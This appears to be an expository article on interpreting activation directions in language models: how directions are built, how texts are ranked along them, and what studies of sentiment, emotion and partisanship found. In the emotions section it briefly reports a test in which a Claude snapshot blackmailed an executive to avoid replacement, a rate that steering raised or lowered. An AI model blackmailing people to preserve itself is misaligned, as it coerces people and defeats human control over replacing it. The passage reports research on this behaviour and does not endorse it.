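# Interpreting directions in language model activations through the texts that score highest and lowest on them

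## What a direction is and how texts are ranked along it

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and to do this it turns each piece into a long list of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, have found that position along a single direction among those numbers often tracks some property of the text, such as its language or sentiment. A direction is itself an unlabeled list of numbers, so researchers have to work out which property it tracks. One common way is to rank many texts by how far they lie along the direction and then read the ones at the two ends.

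The method can also be used to study how training changes a model. Developers first train a model on a large body of general text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data, and post-training is the set of stages that turn a base model into an assistant. If such training moves a model's activations along some direction, the texts that score highest and lowest on that direction might show what the model learned. How much they show depends partly on how the texts are ranked, and some ranking choices change the result considerably.

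### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically of thousands of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector. A feedforward block (MLP) then takes the updated vector as input and adds its output to it. The running sum of these additions is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix with one column per token in its vocabulary, and the products determine the probabilities for the next token.

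An activation here is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Attention in these models doesn't use later tokens, so a token's activation can carry information only about that token and the text before it. The activation at the last token of a passage can therefore represent the whole passage, and some studies score only that activation.

### The linear representation hypothesis

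Each activation has d numbers, so each token of a text corresponds to a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector in that space that is proposed to represent a property. Such proposals rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions. The hypothesis goes back to an observation about word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described it in terms of features, which are properties of the input. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and an activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x_i is the strength of feature i. The paper also showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

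Chris Olah later wrote, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), that this formulation had conflated two claims. The first is that each feature occupies a single dimension, and the second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah regards the second claim as the deeper one. It also gives a reason to read extreme texts, because if strength is distance along the direction, the texts farthest out should show the property most plainly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists a further expectation, that a feature's direction should be the same across contexts and languages. Otherwise, texts from different sources would not be comparable on one scale.

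The word "represent" hides some ambiguity. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three readings of it in the literature:

- The differences between matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) all lie along one line.
- A linear function of the activation predicts the concept.
- Adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

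They proved that these readings fit together under suitable definitions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), however, argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one need not support another. They reason that a vector added to activations and a vector used to measure them transform differently when the coordinates of the space change, even though a computer stores both as the same kind of list. Ranking texts is a form of measurement, so a direction may sort texts very well and still have little effect when a researcher adds it to the activations while the model runs, which is known as steering.

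*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simplified mathematical model that the next-token objective and the implicit bias of gradient descent together favour linear representations of concepts. There are exceptions, as the title of *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) indicates.

### Where directions come from

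The simplest recipe is the difference of means. A researcher collects texts with a property and texts without it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

Any other difference between the two groups also contributes to v. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that even a pair as simple as "king" and "queen" could represent male and female, words beginning with k and words beginning with q, or neighbouring cards in a pack.

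A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled texts to predict the property. It takes the dot product of the activation with a weight vector w and converts the result to a probability. Training adjusts w until the predictions fit the labels, and the trained w then serves as the direction. A probe can rely on anything in the texts that helps predict the labels. In an example from Park and colleagues, the French texts in a corpus are mostly about men, so a probe for French could learn to detect texts about men, or the reverse.

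Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. The researcher has to work out afterwards what each direction means, and may not succeed.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also work without labels, but they produce thousands of directions at once. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary, with only a few weights above zero for any one token. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature with an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature is active on a token. The SAE multiplies the decoder vector by that strength and adds the result to its reconstruction.

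A trained steering vector is chosen for its effect on the model's output. An optimiser adjusts the vector, which is added to the model's activations, until the model produces the desired responses, while the model's weights stay frozen. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built a software library for steering, class this method as learning-based.

Finally, some directions are already part of the model. A neuron is a single hidden unit in an MLP. Ferrando and colleagues write the MLP's output as a sum over neurons, n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …, where n is a neuron's activation on the current token and w is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by n. The neuron takes its input along a different vector, so ranking texts by its activation is different from ranking them by how far the residual stream lies along w.

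*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these directions order texts for 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models, using passages that another language model had written with or without the concept. Its measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Difference of means averaged 0.942, probes 0.940, trained steering vectors 0.912 and the first principal component 0.652. SAE features averaged 0.695 when chosen by their published labels and 0.917 when chosen using labelled passages, which suggests that the published labels caused much of the shortfall. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the same passages, so these figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are. The results also support the worry that a direction can be good for measuring a concept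 but poor for adding it. On a steering test scored from 0 to 2, probe directions got 0.098 and difference-of-means directions 0.239, although the two had sorted texts about equally well.

Different methods of computing a direction sometimes give similar results. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play hundreds of characters. They computed the first principal component of the resulting activations, and also the difference between the activations for the models' default behaviour and those for the average character. At the middle layer of each model, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71. They still recommend the difference for anyone repeating the work, because the first component in another model may not be the same axis.

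### The ranking procedure

Given a direction, corpus search, which means scoring every passage of a large text collection to find the extreme ones, goes as follows.

1. Choose a corpus, a layer, and a direction v at that layer, scaled to length 1.
2. Run the model over the corpus and record the activation h of every token at that layer.
3. Compute the mean μ of these activations and subtract it from each one.
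4. Score each token, either by the dot product v·(h − μ) or by the cosine similarity, which is the same number divided by the length of h − μ.
5. Reduce each text to one number, usually the maximum or the mean of its token scores.
6. Sort the texts and read those at the high end and those at the low end.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. Then they projected a large, separate collection of documents and chats onto the resulting directions and read the snippets that scored highest. Using a separate collection matters because the stories used to compute a direction will naturally score high on it.

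*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) explains why a text scores higher on an average that includes its own activation. If the average is over n texts, the score includes the squared length of that activation, divided by n. In a space of many dimensions, this term is large compared with the contributions of the other texts, and it would inflate the score even if all the activations were random. The paper corrects for this by rebuilding the direction without a text before scoring that text.

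As an example in three dimensions, let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and μ = (1, 1, 1), and take four texts of one token each.

| Text | h | h − μ | Length of h − μ | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 5, 1) | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| B | (11, 1, 13) | (10, 0, 12) | 15.6 | 6.0 | 0.38 |
| C | (−2, −3, 1) | (−3, −4, 0) | 5 | −5.0 | −1.00 |
| D | (1, 1, 9) | (0, 0, 8) | 8 | 0 | 0 |

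For B the dot product is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 12 = 6.0, and dividing by 15.6 gives a cosine of 0.38. The dot product ranks B first and the cosine ranks A first, so the choice of score decides which text a reader will take as typical of the direction. Both rankings are valid. B lies farther along v than A, but it differs from the average text mostly in the third coordinate, where v is zero. Someone who reads B to learn what v means is therefore likely to notice a feature unrelated to v. A differs from the average only along v. D lies farther from the mean than A does, but scores zero on both measures.

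Real activations resemble B more than A. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a direction separating true from false statements accounts for 0.49% to 17% of the variation among activations, depending on the task. Most of the variation lies along other directions, and cosines with any single direction tend to be small.

One reason to use the cosine is that modern transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block uses it, so a block's output depends more on the vector's direction than on its length. This supports the cosine only partly, because the model rescales h itself, not h − μ.

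Subtracting the mean μ affects cosines more than dot products. It lowers every dot product by the same amount, v·μ, which is 1.4 here, so the order of the texts stays the same and only the zero point changes. Without the subtraction, D would score 1.4 and appear to have a little of the property. With cosines, the order can change too. The activations (1.6, 1.8, 1) and (7, 7, 3) have cosines of 1.00 and 0.96 with the mean subtracted, but 0.92 and 0.95 without. Studies differ on whether to subtract a mean and which one to use. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses the mean of the examples that trained the direction, while *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the average over 100 assorted baseline words. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, subtract the mean before running PCA, but the cosine formula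 they give for ranking examples uses the original activation.

Both scores depend on lengths and angles that training does not fully determine. Park and colleagues observe that training constrains a model only through its output probabilities, and that stretching or shearing the space of final activations leaves those probabilities unchanged if the output matrix is adjusted to compensate. With that adjustment, dividing the third coordinate in the example by 12 would raise B's cosine from 0.38 to about 0.60 without changing the model's predictions. Park and colleagues propose measuring angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. Most studies that rank texts still use ordinary dot products and cosines.

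Ranking texts also requires a choice of how to combine each text's token scores into one score. If one text's tokens score 5, 0, 0, 0 and another's score 2, 2, 2, 2, the maximum ranks the first text higher (5 against 2) and the mean ranks the second higher (2 against 1.25). The maximum is better for finding properties that appear in a single word, while the mean is better for properties that run through a passage, though it can miss a brief one in a long text. Kang and colleagues averaged over all tokens for mathematical solutions, where the relevant patterns extend over the whole derivation. For refusals of harmful requests they used a single token, because the first token of the answer largely determines whether the model refuses. The maximum works poorly for finding the lowest-scoring texts. A text whose tokens score 3 and −9 has a higher maximum than a text whose tokens both score 0,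 so it ranks higher despite its strongly negative token. Sorting by the minimum places it below the other text.

### What the low end can mean

The two ends of a ranking are sometimes opposites, as people tend to assume. For example, if v is the average activation on praise minus the average on complaint, praise should score high and complaint low. Park and colleagues define each two-valued concept with an order, such as male to female, so that reversing the order reverses the sign of the vector.

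Even then, the low end depends on which contrasting texts the researcher chose. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) pairs the same positive film reviews with several kinds of text, including negative ("I found the film painfully dull"), descriptive ("I watched the film in the evening"), and indifferent ("I had no strong feelings about the film"). The difference of means from any of these pairings could be labeled "positive sentiment" and should rank enthusiastic reviews highest, but the lowest-ranked texts may differ from one pairing to another.

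Many properties have no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a text is about an animal. Texts that are not about animals have nothing else in common, so a theme found among the lowest-scoring ones may only reflect which texts happened to be in the corpus.

The low end can also have its own property, unrelated to the one at the top. Toy networks do this when they have too few dimensions, by placing two features on one line with opposite signs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) documents such a network, in which two pairs of features had cosine similarities of −0.9998 and −0.9999, and an SAE trained on it learned one vector for each pair. It is unclear how often large language models do the same. It is sensible to allow for the possibility at least for neurons,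 as the explanation prompt in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) does by asking for a description of a neuron's positive or negative activations, one at a time.

SAE features are a special case because the usual kinds have no low end. The encoder computes a signed number for each token, then replaces everything negative, or everything below a threshold, with zero. Since a feature is inactive on most tokens, nearly the whole corpus ties at zero, and the bottom of the list is in no meaningful order. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the three common designs (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK) all discard negative values, and that a contrast such as male and female must therefore be split across two features or lose one side. The paper's alternative keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. In one example, a single feature was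 positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

An ordinary SAE feature has weak activations that one can read, but these differ from a low end. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations fall on mentions of the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations include "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space and "enterprise" in the name USS Enterprise. These near misses help show how precise the feature is. A researcher can also score texts by their dot product with the decoder vector, which does go below zero, but the feature may simply be inactive on the texts at the bottom of that ranking.

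A principal component has two ends, but which one is "high" is arbitrary. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, and v and −v have the same variance, so the software's choice between them carries no information about the model. Kang and colleagues ran PCA on activations from Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B over the same pool of mathematical solutions. Symbolic calculus appeared at the positive end of the leading component in Llama and at the negative end in Qwen, but flipping either component would remove this difference. What appeared at the end opposite calculus is informative, because flipping doesn't change it. In Llama it was conceptual reasoning about discrete structures such as graphs, and in Qwen it was proofs about strategies in games.

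## What researchers found by reading the top and bottom texts

When researchers build a direction from labelled texts, the labels suggest what it means. Researchers can check that meaning by reading the texts that score highest and lowest in another collection. If a "sadness" direction ranks sad passages highest in ordinary web text, it probably captures more than the quirks of the examples used to build it. Researchers have checked directions for sentiment, emotions and political party this way, but they have reported much more about the highest-scoring texts than the lowest-scoring ones.

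### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. They filled a template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with positive words such as "incredible" or negative ones such as "horrible", and recorded the activation at the adjective. They computed the direction five ways. Three were the difference of means, a probe and the first principal component. The fourth, k-means clustering, sorts the activations into two groups without using labels and takes the direction from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the direction so that changing an activation's position along it changes the model's answer.

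In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar. The difference of means and the probe had a cosine similarity of 0.991. The least similar pair, k-means and DAS, had 0.726, while a random direction had at most 0.024 with any of the five. Tigges and colleagues took this as a sign that all five approximate one underlying direction. The agreement shows that the direction is not an accident of one fitting method, but all five methods used the same adjectives in the same sentence, so a peculiarity of that material could affect every one of them.

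Scoring text that wasn't used to find the direction helps with this problem. The k-means direction came from only 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, but on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, it still placed positive words at one end of the scores and negative words at the other. The same method also found a direction in Pythia-1.4b whose highest- and lowest-scoring text was easy to interpret on the opening of Harry Potter in French.

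The team also quantified this pattern by dividing the range of scores into 20 equal intervals, drawing 20 tokens from each, and asking GPT-4 to label each token in its context as positive, neutral or negative. Most labels were negative at the low end, positive at the high end, and neutral across a wide range in between. Among the top and bottom 0.1% of tokens, the sign of the score matched the label 78% of the time for k-means and 89% for the probe, with the other methods in between. The team gave GPT-4's labels only a cursory check.

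Which texts score highest and lowest also depends on the layer. In "You never fail", the word "fail" scores negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small and positive a few layers later, once the model has taken the "never" into account. Across 27 such phrases, the k-means score at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% of them. A first-layer ranking therefore reflects individual words more than the meaning of the text.

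Reading the top and bottom texts could not show whether the model uses the direction, so the team took pairs of film review phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped only their activations' positions along it. In Pythia-1.4b, this reversed the model's classification in 53.5% of pairs for the DAS direction, 17.4% for the difference of means and 14.8% for k-means, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The k-means direction therefore accounts for a fairly small part of how the model classifies real reviews, even though its top and bottom texts were so easy to interpret.

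### Emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues took more precautions against unrelated properties of the texts when they built their 171 emotion vectors. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. Every emotion had the same topics, such as a towed car or a cancelled party, so a story's topic gave no information about its emotion. They also told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent cheque has bounced carries his belongings to a pawn shop. In one for "nervous", an athlete waits outside the coach's office with sweaty palms.

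The team averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, because the emotion may not be apparent before then. The resulting vectors still responded at times to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed enough principal components p₁, p₂, … to explain half of the variance in those activations. From each emotion vector v they removed the part that lay along these components:

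v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

This correction prevents whatever varies most among emotionless dialogues from influencing the ranking. It mostly reduced token-to-token fluctuation, and the uncorrected vectors gave qualitatively the same findings.

For the corpus search, the team scored Common Corpus, parts of the Pile (both large text collections) and two sets of chatbot conversations. The highest-scoring snippets illustrated the expected emotions. But the team published only high-scoring snippets and gave no count of how many top passages fitted. The snippets show that the vectors can find the right kind of text, but not how reliably they do so or what kind of text scores lowest.

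Reading the top passages was more informative about a second probe, which the researchers rejected. They had trained it to detect the emotion a speaker has throughout a dialogue, even when the speaker doesn't express it. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right one of 15 emotions 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on natural documents, its top passages contained little recognisable emotion and its scores were very low. The researchers concluded that it may have overfitted to its training data. Testing on the held-out dialogues could not have revealed this, because they came from the same generated set as the training data.

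Another check, which needs no corpus, is to multiply a vector by the model's output matrix. This shows which next tokens the vector would make more or less likely. The "desperate" vector raised the likelihood of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and lowered that of "pleased", "amusing" and "enjoying".

The vectors might still have been responding to emotional vocabulary rather than to what a text means. To test this, the team wrote twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as messages about a child's first steps, an eviction notice or a dog's death. They measured each vector at the colon just before the assistant's reply, and the vector for the intended emotion generally scored high. The "loving" vector was active on all twelve, which the team attributed to the assistant's tendency to answer with empathy. A text can apparently score high on "loving" because it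 calls for a kind reply, even if it expresses no love.

In a further test, the researchers kept the wording of a message nearly constant and changed the dose it mentioned. The user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, and the message scored higher on the "terrified" vector at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, mainly in the later layers. Both versions used the same emotional vocabulary, so it can't explain the difference.

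The vectors may stand for emotions or for the situations that usually go with them, and *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the story method cannot separate the two. The objection also applies to the top snippets, because a passage about a man facing bankruptcy would score high on both a vector for desperation and one for being trapped without money. The ban on naming the emotion probably makes the problem worse, since the stories then had to convey it partly through events. Even the Tylenol result fits both accounts, because a larger dose means more danger and more reason for fear.

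Adding the vectors to the activations changed the model's choices, whatever the vectors stand for. The team had Claude choose between 64 activities in pairs and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. An activity's rating correlated with its score on "blissful" at 0.71 and with its score on "hostile" at −0.74. The team then added each of 35 vectors to the activations on the tokens that described half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's scores and the original ratings predicted the effect of adding it (r = 0.85). This is better evidence than a readable list of snippets, because measurements on unaltered activations predicted the results of an intervention.

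The vector added in that experiment was large, about half the typical length of a residual stream vector, but much smaller ones also had effects. In a test scenario where an early snapshot of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so 22% of the time. Adding "desperate" at a tenth of the earlier strength raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to 0%. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect did not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

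### Replications of the emotion vectors

Anthropic did not release its stories or code, so others had to rebuild the procedure from the description. The closest replication is Hollowell (2026), *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Hollowell had Claude write another 205,200 stories and ran them through the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. In Claude, the first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant each emotion is), and the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how intense it is). In Gemma, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. Hollowell counts only valence as replicated, because the arousal result depended on using all 171 emotions and a fairly late layer.

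Results were similar in other open models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used nine stories per emotion and found valence correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the best values over many layers, so they are slightly inflated. The arousal correlation depended on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but only 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model read them. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports valence and arousal structure in three more open models, and *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports it in all six of the Gemma 2 models it tested.

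This agreement partly reflects the ordinary meaning of words. Hollowell also built the vectors from Gemma's static token embeddings, which the model looks up for each token before any layer has run. These vectors already gave a valence correlation of 0.48, and a cosine similarity of 0.96 between "afraid" and "scared". Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues did any steering, so their replications did not test the finding that steering changed Claude's preferences and its blackmail rate.

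Hollowell repeated the corpus search on 47,274 documents and classified the tokens where the scores peaked. The top passages were mostly about the right emotion, but for 52.6% of the vectors the highest-scoring token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Some of this happens with any direction, since 200 random directions peaked on such tokens 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in the same comparison. Across the top twenty documents for each emotion, 148 of the documents contained the emotion's own word, and the score peaked on that word in only nine of them.

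The most common unexpected token was a digit. One of the chat collections replaces people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1", and in a phrase like "NAME_1 was overjoyed" the highest score fell on the 1. This could be an artefact of the placeholders or reflect something the model does. Tigges and colleagues found that models gather the sentiment of a phrase at commas, full stops and names, which have no sentiment of their own. In Pythia-2.8b, removing the sentiment component from every token cut accuracy on film reviews by 38 percentage points, and removing it from the commas alone cut it by 18. A peak on punctuation may be a real part of the signal. In either case, the surrounding passage is a better guide to a vector's meaning than the token with the highest score.

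Some of Gemma's vectors looked worse than the overall results suggest. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" contained no relevant emotion, and a patent for a combustion engine appeared in both lists. Related emotions were also hard to tell apart. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 top passages, and eight of ten joy-related vectors peaked on the same digit in the same document. Such overlap is expected for near-synonyms, since vectors with cosine similarities close to 1 must rank texts almost identically. But someone who read only the top passages would give several of these vectors the same label.

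### Political party

A direction for political party has a label at both ends, unlike the emotion directions, for which the researchers named only the high end. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) built a party direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. At each of the model's 32 layers, Tam trained a probe to predict the author's party from the activations. Prediction was poor in the first few layers and stopped improving around layer 14. Tam chose layer 18 for the main analysis because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained for steering to have an effect. At that layer, high scores mean Republican and low scores mean Democratic.

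The paper gives an AUROC of 0.945 for layer 18, while Tam's follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), gives 0.935 for the same probe. Both figures are correct, but the higher one comes from projecting the tweets onto the finished direction, while the lower one comes from cross-validation. Cross-validation tests a probe on tweets it was not trained on, so it better estimates how well the method works on new tweets. The lower figure may still be too high, because each politician wrote many tweets, and individual writing habits can raise a probe's score if the same politician's tweets appear in both the training and test portions.

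The two groups overlap despite these high figures. Republican tweets had a mean score of 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.097, and Democratic tweets had a mean of −0.086 with a standard deviation of 0.073. Zero is less than one standard deviation below the Republican mean, so a fair number of Republican tweets probably score as Democratic. That seems reasonable, since many of the tweets are not about politics.

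The difference of means did much worse than the probe here, with an AUROC of 0.715. By contrast, the two directions were nearly identical in the sentiment study and sorted texts equally well in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Tam infers that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the probe is also a single direction. A simpler explanation is that tweets vary widely in topic, length and tone, and that a probe, unlike a difference of means, can learn to discount variation that doesn't help to predict the party. The templates in Tigges and colleagues' sentiment study had almost no such variation.

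Tam did not interpret the direction by reading the tweets at its two ends. Instead, Tam trained an SAE on the same tweets, picked out the features that contributed most to predicting the party, and read the thirty tweets on which each was most active. Five of the top ten features had recognisable political content:

| Feature | Content of its top tweets | Party split of the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
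| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration | 30 Republican |
| 27699 | Republican opposition rhetoric | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 19268 | Voting rights and democracy | 30 Democratic |
| 12677 | Social justice, abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |

The party split among a feature's top tweets can be counted, but the feature's description is one reader's judgement. One of Tam's papers describes feature 19268 as voting rights and democracy, and the other describes it as progressive legislative advocacy. Some features had no clear side. The top tweets for feature 7612 were angry ones from both parties, split 16 to 14. The top tweets for feature 32143 came from Republicans by 18 to 2, on topics ranging from Afghanistan to fentanyl. They shared a format of numbered points and cited statistics, which Republicans in this collection happened to use more. Someone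 who saw only the split could easily have taken it for a feature about Republican policy.

All the texts read were tweets that had also been used to train the probe and the SAE, so reading them can't show whether the direction tracks partisanship in other kinds of writing. Steering gives some evidence that it does. Tam tried 150 prompts. On "Medicare for All would", pushing towards the Republican end produced "a nightmare for taxpayers", while pushing the other way produced praise for covering every American. But on "Repealing Obamacare would", both pushes produced arguments against repeal, and sometimes the model's text moved in the opposite direction to the push.

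### One meaningful end or two

The two ends of a direction can each have a label without being opposites. The top tweets for the Republican features were about crime, inflation and the Biden administration, and those for the Democratic features were about voting rights, abortion and guns. The parties talk about different subjects, so the partisan direction looks more like a contrast between Republican topics and Democratic ones than a single scale from left to right.

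Tigges and colleagues raised the same issue about sentiment and concluded that the distinction between one two-ended direction and two one-ended ones is not well defined. They found another direction, x, on which emotionally charged words score high whether they are positive or negative. If y is the sentiment direction, then x + y is a direction for positive words alone and x − y is one for negative words alone. One can equally well start from those two and recover x and y, so both descriptions fit the same activations.

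The choice still matters to someone reading a ranking. The dot product with x + y is the sum of the dot products with x and y, so three invented texts might score as follows.

| Text | Charge, x | Sentiment, y | Positive only, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful film" | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| "A film from 1994" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "A dreadful film" | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The wonderful film scores highest on both y and x + y, so their top texts would look alike. The dreadful film alone scores lowest on y, but on x + y it ties with the film from 1994. The position of neutral texts therefore shows which kind of direction one has. In the sentiment study, neutral texts filled the middle, as they should if both ends are meaningful.

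It isn't known whether the texts that score lowest on an emotion vector express an opposite emotion or none. Each vector compares one emotion with the average of all 171, which doesn't determine where text without any emotion will score. Since "joy" and "sadness" have a negative cosine similarity, joyful passages should score fairly low on "sadness", but neutral ones might score just as low. The tokens that the vectors suppress are only a partial guide. "Calm" suppresses "desperate", which looks like an opposite, but "surprised" suppresses "dignity" and "tonight", which don't. The first principal component of the 171 vectors does have two clear ends, with fear and panic at one and joy and optimism at the other.

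## Writing an explanation from the extremes and scoring its predictions

Reading extreme texts by hand works for a few directions, but an SAE can have millions of features, so automated interpretability pipelines use language models instead. One model, the explainer, reads the extreme texts and writes a description. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the direction will be active in text that the explainer has not seen. If the predictions are accurate, the description has captured something about the direction, although it may still be incomplete.

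### From passages to a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), using GPT-4 both to explain neurons in GPT-2 and to score the explanations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version for SAE features. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of general text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, put the active tokens between double angle brackets, and listed the activation strengths after each passage. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a short description. For one feature, the passages included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and Llama described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

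The layout of the passages affects the quality of the descriptions. Bills and colleagues listed each token next to its activation. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, got better descriptions by leaving the text whole and marking the active tokens. They suspect that numbers between the words make a passage harder for the explainer to read. Prompting the explainer to reason step by step before answering made their descriptions worse.

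A single attempt often misses the pattern, so Choi and colleagues had the explainer write many descriptions and kept the one that predicted best. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top passages were a notice to shareholders in capitals, a Russian sentence about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. One description, about technical information and official documentation, scored 0.01 out of 1. Another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. Someone looking for a shared topic would probably have concluded that the neuron had no meaning.

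### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that its activation is 8 on "stop" in the first two of these invented passages, and 0 on every other word:

- Please don't stop now
- It won't stop raining
- The bus stop moved
- We ate lunch early

Suppose also that the explainer has proposed two descriptions. The broad one is "the word *stop*", and the narrow one is "the word *stop* after *don't*".

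In **simulation**, the scorer predicts the activation of every token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations. With the broad description, the scorer predicts 8 for all three uses of "stop", and the correlation over the 16 words is 0.79. With the narrow description, it predicts 8 only in the first passage, and the correlation is 0.68.

In **detection**, the scorer uses the description to pick the passages in which it expects the feature to be active. It picks the first three passages with the broad description and only the first with the narrow one. Either way, it is right about three of the four passages. Precision is the share of the picked passages that are active, and recall is the share of the active passages that the scorer picks. With the narrow description, the scorer has perfect precision but a recall of only one half, because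 it misses "won't stop". With the broad one, it has perfect recall but a precision of two thirds, because it includes the bus stop.

In **fuzzing**, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. For example, the marks might be right in "Please don't «stop» now" and "It won't «stop» raining" but wrong in "«Please» don't stop now" and "It «won't» stop raining". The scorer judges all four correctly with the broad description, but with the narrow one it wrongly rejects "It won't «stop» raining".

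| Measure | Broad: "stop" | Narrow: "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all four passages | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Simulation, the two active passages only | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Detection, passages judged correctly | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Detection, precision | 2/3 | 1 |
| Detection, recall | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fuzzing, marks judged correctly | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

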